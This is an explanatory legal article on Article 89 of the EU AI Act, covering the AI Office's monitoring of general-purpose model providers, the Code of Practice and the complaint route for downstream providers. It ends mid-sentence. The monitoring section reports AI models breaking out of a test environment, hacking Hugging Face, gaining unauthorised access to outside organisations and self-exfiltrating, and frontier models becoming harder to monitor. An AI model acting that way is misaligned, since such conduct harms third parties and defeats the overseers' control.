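# Article 89 of the EU AI Act: how the AI Office monitors general-purpose AI providers and how downstream providers can complain

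## What Article 89 says and where it fits in the AI Act

Article 89 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has two paragraphs. The first allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to monitor whether suppliers of general-purpose AI models comply with the Act. The second gives businesses that build products on those models a right to complain when they believe a supplier has broken the Act. General-purpose models are the large, adaptable models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as many smaller products.

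*Article 89*, in the online copy of the Act maintained by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, has a one-sentence paragraph on monitoring. Under it, the AI Office "may take the necessary actions" to monitor how model providers implement and comply with the Act, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice". The paragraph does not list those actions. The codes are voluntary documents that explain how a company can meet its duties, and the relevant one here is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the Code).

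The complaint paragraph is longer because it fixes what a complaint has to contain. A complaint must be "duly reasoned" and give at least:

- a point of contact at the company that provides the model;
- the relevant facts, the provisions of the Act concerned, and the complainant's reasons for considering that the company infringed the Act;
- any other information the complainant considers relevant, including, where appropriate, information it gathered on its own initiative.

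The middle item takes the most work, because the complainant has to connect the facts to a duty in the Act. A model that has become slower, more expensive or less accurate may reasonably annoy the complainant, but that alone does not meet this requirement.

### The companies and the regulator

A small firm might sell a contract-review tool that flags clauses that look risky in the supply agreements or leases its customers upload. The firm pays a large developer for access to the tool's underlying language model, which the firm did not train. Access is through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The firm has added its own instructions, a library of standard clauses and a website.

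The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that AI models are components of AI systems and need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. Under the Act, the developer's language model is the model in this product, and the contract-review tool is the system.

Article 3(63) defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It would also exclude a model that could only spot indemnity clauses, so a firm that had built on such a model could not use Article 89 against its supplier.

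The *model provider* is the company that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also normally counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system that it makes available in the EU. The exception is for certain purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights, and it does not cover models with systemic risk.

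The contract-review firm is a *downstream provider*, which Article 3(68) defines as the provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model. The model can be the provider's own or come from another company under a contract. Read literally, the definition makes a developer that runs a chatbot on its own model its own downstream provider.

The firm could become a model provider by adapting the model, but only if it made significant modifications, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, which summarises non-binding guidelines of July 2025. Light further training on a few thousand old contracts should not make it one. The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

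Article 3(47) defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, and references to it in the Act mean the Commission. Some of the articles below give a power to "the AI Office" and others to "the Commission". A company can learn from this wording which staff it will deal with, but little about whose legal act it will receive.

### The duties that the AI Office supervises

Articles 53, 54 and 55 contain the main duties of model providers. Article 53 sets out the general duties. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, lists four things a model provider must do.

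The provider of a general-purpose AI model must draw up technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must prepare separate information for companies that intend to build the model into their systems. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

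The second duty matters most to the contract-review firm. The information must give system builders a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. If the model tends to lose track of defined terms in very long documents, the firm needs to know that before it promises customers a complete review. The model provider may still protect trade secrets and intellectual property, so the two sides could disagree about how much it must disclose.

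A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), architecture and usage information, does not have to supply either set of documentation unless the model has systemic risk. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. A firm that built its tool on such a model would therefore have fewer grounds for complaint, at least in principle.

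Many model providers have their headquarters outside the EU. Article 54 requires them to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a model on the EU market. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, and answer and cooperate with the AI Office. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaching the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. The same open-source exception applies, and it again excludes models with systemic risk.

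Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to these models' high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on the models. The market effect must come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The duties, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, are to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of systemic risks,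 including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

Article 89 covers "an infringement of this Regulation", which is broader than a breach of Articles 53 to 55. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is only for alleged breaches of those three articles.

### Article 89 among Articles 88 to 94

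Member States and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act, which Marcelin (2026) calls a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Enforcement is centralised for general-purpose models, where Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office, according to the text of *Article 88* on the website Springlex. National market surveillance authorities, which police AI systems in each Member State, may ask the Commission to use its powers where that is necessary and proportionate to help them carry out their own tasks.

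So a national authority oversees the contract-review tool, and the Commission oversees the model inside it. If the model's developer had launched its own contract-review tool, the AI Office would generally supervise both the tool and the model, because Article 75(1) now gives it exclusive competence over systems whose maker also provides the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider. Exceptions include regulated products and some systems in the administration of justice.

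Lawmakers centralised supervision to make best use of expertise and synergies at EU level, according to the preamble (European Commission, *Recital 162*). The same recital says downstream providers may complain in order "to support effective monitoring" by the AI Office. This treats the contract-review firm as a source of information about a supplier it knows well. The Act's layout supports this reading. The general right to complain to a market surveillance authority, Article 85, is in a section headed "Remedies", while Article 89 is in the next section, on supervision, and offers the complainant no compensation.

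Besides monitoring and complaints, the AI Office can learn of possible problems through qualified alerts from the scientific panel under Article 90. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page describes the panel as a body of 60 independent experts. The panel needs at least a simple majority of its members to issue an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*.

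Like a complaint, an alert must be duly reasoned and give a point of contact, the facts and any other relevant information, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. But the panel does not have to identify a provision that the model provider has breached. It can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, even if the provider has broken no rule.

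Article 90 also expressly allows the Commission to use its powers to assess the matter the panel has raised, once it has informed the AI Board (the body of Member State representatives). Article 89 has no matching sentence for complaints, but this probably matters little, since the Commission's power to demand information does not depend on how it came to suspect a problem.

The power to compel providers begins with Article 91, which allows the Commission to request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself, after consulting the Board, if the answers are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access to the model for this purpose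 through an API or even to its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can request corrective action, ranging from compliance with Articles 53 and 54 to withdrawing or recalling the model.

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies already have under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation (Springlex, *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*). The fines are in Article 101, in a different chapter.

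If the contract-review firm complained that its supplier never produced the information for system builders, the Commission could ask the supplier for the documents under Article 91. If they didn't exist, it could request under Article 93 that the supplier write them, probably without needing to test the model.

### Dates and current wording

The duties of model providers in Articles 53 to 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 89 and the Commission's powers to enforce those duties followed on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the Commission expected providers to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff, according to its page on the guidelines for model providers. Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

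The model's release date can determine whether a complaint is premature. If the contract-review firm relies on a model that reached the EU market in October 2025, the duties have applied to that model since its release. If the model came out in March 2025, its provider has until August 2027 to comply, so a complaint in late 2026 about missing documentation would probably be too early.

The Digital Omnibus, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote or postponed large parts of the AI Act but did not change Articles 88 to 94. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 89 began to apply. Its numbered amendments go from Article 77 straight to Article 95, so Article 89 keeps its 2024 wording. Articles 53 to 55, the definitions of the companies involved and the 2027 date for older models are also unchanged. A new paragraph in Article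 64 requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the annual negotiations over the EU budget.

Article 89 still refers to "approved" codes of practice, although the Commission no longer approves codes by implementing act, a formal legal measure. The 2024 text of Article 56(6) allowed it to do so, but the Digital Omnibus removed that option on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The sensible reading is that a code assessed as adequate now counts as "approved" under Article 89. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus supports this reading by confirming that providers should be able to rely on such codes.

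## How the AI Office monitors model providers and what the Code of Practice changes

Most of what the AI Office knows about a general-purpose model comes from the company that built it. The company publishes some of this information, volunteers some, has to report some by law, and hands over the rest when the Commission asks. In practice, the "necessary actions" that Article 89(1) allows are mostly collecting and checking this information.

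The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) (the Guidelines) describe monitoring as a task of the AI Office, whereas the Act says only that the Office "may" do it. Neither text settles whether Article 89 lets the AI Office force a company to do anything, but it probably does not. Article 91 sets conditions for a formal request, such as a warning about fines, and these would be pointless if the AI Office could demand the same documents under Article 89. Recital 33 of the Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, applies this principle to the AI Office's separate powers over AI systems: the Office may not use a general power to get round the limits on a related specific one. The recital does not cover models, but the same logic seems to apply.

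Even without compelling companies to cooperate, the AI Office can read what they publish, talk to their staff, study complaints and presumably try out a model by paying for access like any customer.

### What reaches the AI Office

The training summary is the easiest source to check, because the provider has to publish it. Providers' record so far is poor. Before enforcement began, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed summaries, while leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions of their data. In August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, many developers had still published only sketchy information or none.

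A missing training data summary is easy to spot, although older models may lawfully lack one until August 2027. A vague summary is harder to deal with because the AI Office has to decide whether a phrase like "publicly available web data" is "sufficiently detailed", and the provider may well disagree.

The technical documentation should give the AI Office much more, but the provider keeps it until somebody asks for it. Signatories of the Code can use a standard Model Documentation Form, which should at least make their answers easier to compare.

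Providers of models with systemic risk send the AI Office more information without waiting for a request. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory writes a framework for how it will assess and manage systemic risks across its models. Before releasing each of these models, it also gives the AI Office a report describing the risks it found and how it addressed them. The AI Office can compare the report with the framework. Providers that haven't signed the Code don't have to use these formats, but the European Commission expects them to report proactively too.

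Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents whether or not they have signed the Code of Practice. In its Guidelines, the Commission interprets this duty broadly. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks, theft of the model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control. It also covers any malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to one of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act after its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

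At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office also explained how providers can analyse the way people use a model after release to better assess its risks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. This analysis can help because tests before release can miss uses that nobody thought of.

The Commission also encourages providers to cooperate informally with the AI Office while they are still training a model. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls the approach before August 2026 very cooperative. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he saw it first-hand, but from the providers' side.

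### Signatories and everyone else

The Code has three chapters. Any provider can use the transparency and copyright chapters to show that it complies with Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter does the same for Article 55, so it matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also lists xAI, the developer of Grok, as a signatory of only the safety chapter.

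The Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, which gives the AI Office something more concrete to check. For example, Measure 1.3 of the copyright chapter requires signatories to let rights holders find out which web crawlers (programs that collect web pages) they use for training and how those crawlers treat robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not access. The AI Office can look for that information on a signatory's website. If a company hasn't signed the Code, the AI Office first has to find out what the company's copyright policy is and then judge whether it satisfies the Act.

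Under paragraph 95 of the European Commission's Guidelines, a provider that does not follow the Code has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. One method the Guidelines suggest is a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. This makes the Code a benchmark even for providers that reject it. These providers may also face more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's life, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply. That reason is fair, and the prospect of more requests also gives providers an incentive to sign the Code.

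xAI falls on both sides of this line. The AI Office can check its handling of systemic risks against the Code, but xAI must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The information for companies that build on a model is one of the transparency duties. If the contract-review firm from the previous section had built its tool on Grok, the part of the Act it cared about most would be one where its supplier had made no commitment under the Code.

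Meta has not signed any part of the Code of Practice, as far as the public record shows. In May 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) called it the most prominent non-signatory among the major providers, and it is still missing from the Commission's list. The Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear there, but there is no sign that Meta has changed its mind. It would have to show by other means that it meets all its duties.

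Signing has two smaller advantages. When setting a fine, the Commission may count the commitments a company has carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor. According to the European Commission's answers to questions about the Code, the AI Office also will not necessarily treat it as a broken commitment if a company does not fully implement the Code immediately after signing. It will assume the company is acting in good faith and help it. A signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can then decide whether to sign the new version.

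Signatories also meet regularly with their regulator in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. They set it up to apply the Code consistently. CADE reports that its July 2026 meeting covered crawlers, the monitoring of released models, and "marginal-risk" clauses. These clauses in a company's safety framework cover going ahead with more capable models because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This guidance is useful to a company drafting its framework, and a company that hasn't signed the Code would presumably get it later, if at all.

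### What the Code does in law

A company can breach the Code without infringing the Act, because the duties are in Articles 53 to 55 and the Code is one way to show that a company meets most of them. If a signatory never publishes the information about its crawlers, for example, it has failed to carry out Measure 1.3. Whether it has also infringed Article 53 depends on whether its copyright policy is still adequate without that information. The company may try to prove its compliance by other means, as Meta must, but its position would be weaker because it had told the AI Office that it would comply by following the Code.

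A company can also follow the Code and still be in breach. Following the Code does not create a *presumption of conformity*, the rule under which a regulator must treat a company as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary. For these duties, that presumption comes from following harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt itself if those standards are late or unsatisfactory. Under paragraph 100 of the Guidelines, the Code is a temporary tool until harmonised standards exist. In practice, a signatory that follows the Code probably faces little risk, because the Commission would have to explain why measures it had itself found adequate were not enough.

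The missing presumption is also why lawmakers saw no need to keep the Commission's power to approve codes, but the word "approved" remains in Article 89(1). The Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate, but the Commission never used its approval power to give the Code "general validity within the Union". On a strict reading, Article 89(1) now refers to a kind of code that does not exist and can no longer be created.

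That would leave the words without effect, which courts normally try to avoid. This is another reason to read "approved" as "assessed as adequate". The new Article 56(6) also requires the Commission to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it assesses a code, which is the closest thing to approval now in the Act. The leftover "approved" looks like an oversight. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus seems to contain another, since it refers to Article 54(2) but the rule on relying on codes is in Article 55(2).

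This makes little difference. The word "including" shows that adherence to codes is only one example of what the AI Office may monitor, and a company that relies on the Code to show compliance has little basis to object when the AI Office checks whether it follows the Code. Article 56(6) separately requires the Commission and the Board to monitor how participants achieve the codes' objectives.

The word could matter if a commitment in the Code went further than the Act. A signatory might then argue that the AI Office has no authority to monitor that commitment, because keeping it is not needed to comply with the Act. The AI Office would want to rely on the reference to codes in Article 89(1). But a signatory with a strong objection could instead withdraw its signature.

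### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Each was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to a Commission spokesman cited in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

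The requests had two subjects. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
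- how they monitor the use of a model once it is public.

The other questions, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Borak's report could give the impression that all of them had to answer on safety too. Euractiv's more detailed account is probably right, since Mätzler also says the Article 55 questions were additional ones for providers of models with systemic risk.

According to Virkkunen, the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She said the Commission left some providers out of the safety requests because it had already been in close dialogue with them for months. So what a provider publishes and how it deals with the Commission informally can affect whether it receives a formal request. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another,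 and the company then risks a fine for not answering.

The Commission's list of signatories has 22 names, including xAI. Even if all 22 received a request, at least nine recipients must have been companies not on the list. This is consistent with the warning that companies outside the Code would hear from the AI Office more often, but it doesn't prove it, because the Commission has not named the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. A week later, Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies meet their obligations, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

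OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code, but in October the AI Office turned to them over incidents involving their models. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) shows that by 12 October the Commission was demanding answers from both companies about the risks of their models. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarises Euronews' 14 October report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

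*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Commission spokesperson's description of the questions. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Some of these questions may belong to a later round, since the newsletter appeared in late November.

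Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also looks weaker for a model already on sale, because the Act's definition excludes only models used for research before they reach the market. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If customers in the EU could already use Sol, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the model was outside the Act, though it could still argue that the Act doesn't cover the test.

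By 6 December 2026, the Commission had received replies to its requests but had published no findings. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The results of the copyright questions do not appear to be public either.

### Staff

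The unit with the new powers had 36 people on 28 July 2026, according to Stan. Three days later, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It isn't clear whether the two figures overlap or add up to 74 people. If they overlap, there is little more than one person for each company that received a request in August, and these people also have to read reports, evaluate models and answer complaints.

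In May 2026, Christoph considered the AI Office significantly under-resourced. He pointed out that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. He added that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has since added to the office's work by giving it exclusive supervision of many AI systems.

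The Commission does not seem to have responded directly to the figure of 160. The closest it has come is the 38 additional people and the appointment of a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, which Mätzler mentions. The Act's new promise of adequate resources does not include a number.

Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which Pour Demain returned to the subject, joined by The Future Society and CeSIA. The three organisations argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results. This seems to me the more serious criticism, because extra staff would help only if some of them could run the tests themselves.

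## Who can complain, about what, and how

The AI Office has few people who can test models, but companies that build on those models learn how they behave by working with them. Article 89(2) gives only these companies, called downstream providers, the right to complain about a model provider. A complainant must therefore first show that it is a downstream provider.

### Who counts as a downstream provider

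A typical downstream provider is a firm that uses a model through an API and sells a product built around it, so the contract-review firm qualifies. It should also qualify if it buys access through a cloud platform. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the model's provider. By the same logic, the complaint should name the developer, not the cloud company.

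A firm doesn't have to sell anything to be able to complain. Under the Guidelines, a company may be the provider of a system if it integrates a model and puts the system into service in the EU, so a bank that builds an assistant for its own staff could probably complain too.

The definition of a downstream provider in Article 3(68) mentions models that another entity provides "based on contractual relations". A firm that downloads a model may never have dealt with its developer, but the licence is probably enough. The phrase also follows the words "regardless of whether", which suggests that lawmakers wanted to cover every source of supply. However, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution, the Guidelines treat the firm that brings the model into the EU inside its own product as the model's provider, which leaves that firm with nobody to complain about.

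Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, rarely makes a firm a model provider, because only a significant modification does. The indicative test in the Guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If a company cannot know or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

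Suppose the contract-review firm fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 4,000 old contracts of 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by the usual rule of thumb, so one pass through the contracts takes about 1.7 × 10^19 operations. That is roughly 1/2,000 of the lower of the two fallback thresholds, so the firm remains an ordinary downstream provider.

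A company whose modification exceeds the threshold has its own duties for that modification. It could probably still complain about the original developer if it also provides a system, but the Act does not settle this. A company that fine-tunes a model and sells only the model is not a downstream provider, because it does not provide a system.

A firm that is still choosing a model supplier may have a right to a model's documentation but no right to complain if the provider refuses to share it. Article 53(1)(b) requires model providers to inform companies that "intend to integrate" the model, whereas Article 3(68) defines a downstream provider as one that "integrates" it. Building a prototype might be enough to make the firm a downstream provider, although nobody has tested this.

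### Routes for everyone else

A law firm that only subscribes to the contract-review tool is not a downstream provider, but it can complain under *Article 85*. That article allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. For this tool, that is a national authority, because the tool and the model come from different companies.

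If the model's developer also made the tool, the complaint would usually go to the AI Office through a separate web form. The European Commission requires complainants to name the country where the incident occurred and describe it in detail. The AI Office may pass the complaint to a national authority if the complainant consents.

A consumer group can use Article 85 in the same way when, for example, a chatbot misleads people. But the AI Office's form excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, so a group that objects to a missing training summary has no formal channel to the AI Office, even though the summary is supposed to be public. The group can still send a letter as an informal tip, which the AI Office can act on.

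Rightsholders, such as authors and publishers, are in a similar position, except that they can complain directly to companies that have signed the copyright chapter of the Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Measure 1.5 requires these signatories to give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain electronically. They must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. A rightsholder can also go to court under copyright law, which the Code does not change. xAI has not signed the copyright chapter, so it has not made these commitments.

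A publisher may have a better option if it runs its own AI product. A newspaper is a downstream provider if it offers readers a chatbot, built on another company's model, for searching its archive. The Commission's channel accepts complaints about copyright policies and training summaries, and does not require that the complainant was harmed in its role as an AI provider. The newspaper could therefore bring a complaint that a novelist with the same grievance could not.

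The whistleblower tool is for individuals with a professional connection to a provider or deployer. It covers suspected breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. For example, an engineer at the model's developer who knows that the documentation is false could use it. Whistleblowers can follow their report and answer questions anonymously through a secure inbox, according to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site. The contract-review firm cannot use the tool as a company, and it is unclear whether one of its employees is closely enough connected to the supplier to use it.

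### What a complaint can be about

The European Commission's complaint channel of 31 July 2026 is narrower than the right to complain in Article 89(2), because it accepts only complaints alleging breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The Commission's 2025 Guidelines described the right without narrowing it.

In practice the difference is small, because a complaint under Article 89(2) must concern a model provider, and most of the duties of model providers are in those three articles. The clearest omission is Article 52, which requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model meets the condition for systemic risk. A downstream provider that suspects its supplier of failing to notify could allege a breach of Article 55 instead, since the Commission considers that the extra duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition, even if the provider has not notified it.

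The other omissions mostly concern AI systems. A complaint that a supplier's own chatbot breaks the rules for AI systems belongs on the Article 85 form.

The complaint channel is broad enough for most complainants, and a web page cannot reduce a right that the Act grants. A downstream provider whose complaint concerns only Article 52 could send it to the AI Office by letter, citing Article 89(2), and the AI Office would struggle to justify refusing to read it.

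### Missing or inadequate information

Downstream providers are most likely to complain that a model provider has not given them the information Article 53(1)(b) requires. This duty protects them, and they already hold most of the evidence. They would find it much harder to support a suspicion about the model provider's cybersecurity or risk assessment.

The information must contain at least the items in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which include:

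- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it suits, and the acceptable use policy;
- the release date, distribution methods and licence;
- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to build the model into a system;
- where applicable, the type, origin and curation of the data used for training, testing and validation.

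Annex XII does not mention error rates or known weaknesses. A model provider could therefore supply every item on the list and still fail to give downstream providers the good understanding of the model's limitations that Article 53(1)(b) also requires. For example, a downstream provider could know the maximum input size without knowing how well the model processes inputs of that length.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) compares the documentation with "model cards", a voluntary format that covers performance benchmarks and known failure modes. Teichmann argues that standardising this exchange ensures that system builders get what they need. That seems too optimistic, since the annex requires less than a good model card contains. He is more persuasive in arguing that the duty matters because companies that build high-risk systems, such as software for screening job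 applicants, must assess risks and write their own technical documentation, and they depend on the supplier for part of the content.

A model provider's documentation must help downstream providers comply with the Act, but it is less clear whether it must also help them comply with other laws, such as data protection law. Recital 101 refers to obligations "under this or other regulations", but Article 53 mentions only the Act, so a complaint should rely on the article rather than the recital.

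The Code makes the duty more specific by requiring signatories to publish contact information that downstream providers can use to request documentation (Measure 1.2 of the *Transparency Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy). Google does this on its *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* page, which also gives a separate route for copyright complaints.

Signatories must offer the standard documentation without waiting for a request. The European Commission's Model Documentation Form marks which items go to downstream providers. They get a range for the number of parameters, for example, but not the description of how the developer looked for bias in the training data. The AI Office can ask for the exact number of parameters. A complaint that a signatory disclosed only a range for that number would probably fail, because the Commission has found the Code adequate.

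The form has no field for known weaknesses, but in Measure 1.2 signatories also promise to provide additional information on request if a downstream provider needs it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations, or to comply with the Act. They have 14 days to provide it, except in exceptional circumstances, while the Act itself sets no deadline. They may still protect trade secrets.

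### When the open-source exemption applies

The duty to inform system builders does not apply to a model that qualifies as open-source under Article 53(2), unless the model has systemic risk. Many models called "open" may not qualify, because the European Commission's Guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require an extra licence once a product has a certain number of users. Narrow safety restrictions are acceptable if proportionate and objective.

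The provider also must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. A model available only on the provider's paid platform fails this test, as does one that is free for academics but not for businesses. The provider may charge for optional support, as long as the model remains free to use without it.

The exemption also requires the developer to publish information on the model's usage. The Guidelines interpret this to include at least the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means for integrating it. A developer that releases the weights with almost no explanation may therefore lose the exemption and have to provide the full documentation.

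Even when the exemption applies, a downstream provider can complain that the model's provider has no copyright policy or has not published a summary of the training content. Such a complaint would be of little help to a firm that wants to know why its tool misreads leases.

### Filing the complaint

The complainant completes every mandatory field of the template on the European Commission's page for the channel and signs it. According to PPC Land's description of the channel's privacy statement, the Commission will not process a complaint if mandatory information is missing. The personal data it collects includes names, email and postal addresses, and the status or capacity of the person who submits the complaint.

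The complainant must then explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider. The Commission does not prescribe specific proof. In a simple case, a supply contract or API invoice, plus a link to the product, should be enough. A firm that uses downloaded weights could attach the licence and a record of the version it installed.

The complaint then gives the supplier's point of contact, the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for alleging an infringement. The Commission encourages supporting documents but does not require them. It asks complainants to leave out other people's personal data unless strictly necessary, so the contract-review firm should not attach its customers' leases but could test the model on invented ones.

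The complaint can be in any official EU language. The complainant sends the signed form to a dedicated email address, receives a reference number and quotes it in later correspondence. The AI Office will tell the complainant if the complaint is ineligible or outside its remit.

The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones. The supplier may later gain access to the file. Even without it, the supplier might guess who complained if only one customer had been asking about defined terms in long leases. PPC Land notes that complaining about a supplier you depend on is a commercial decision as well as a legal one. For a small firm that can't easily replace its model, that commercial risk may be the strongest reason not to file.

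### A hypothetical complaint

Suppose the contract-review firm's supplier has signed the whole Code and released its model in the EU in October 2025. The model is closed, meaning that customers cannot download it. The firm notices that the tool often confuses defined terms in long leases. A weak complaint might read:

> The model is unreliable and has got worse since the spring. It misses risky clauses in long contracts and our customers are angry. Support ignores us. The provider should fix the model or give us our money back.

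All of this may be true, but the Act does not require a model to be good at reading leases, and Article 89 does not provide refunds. A stronger version of the same grievance would be:

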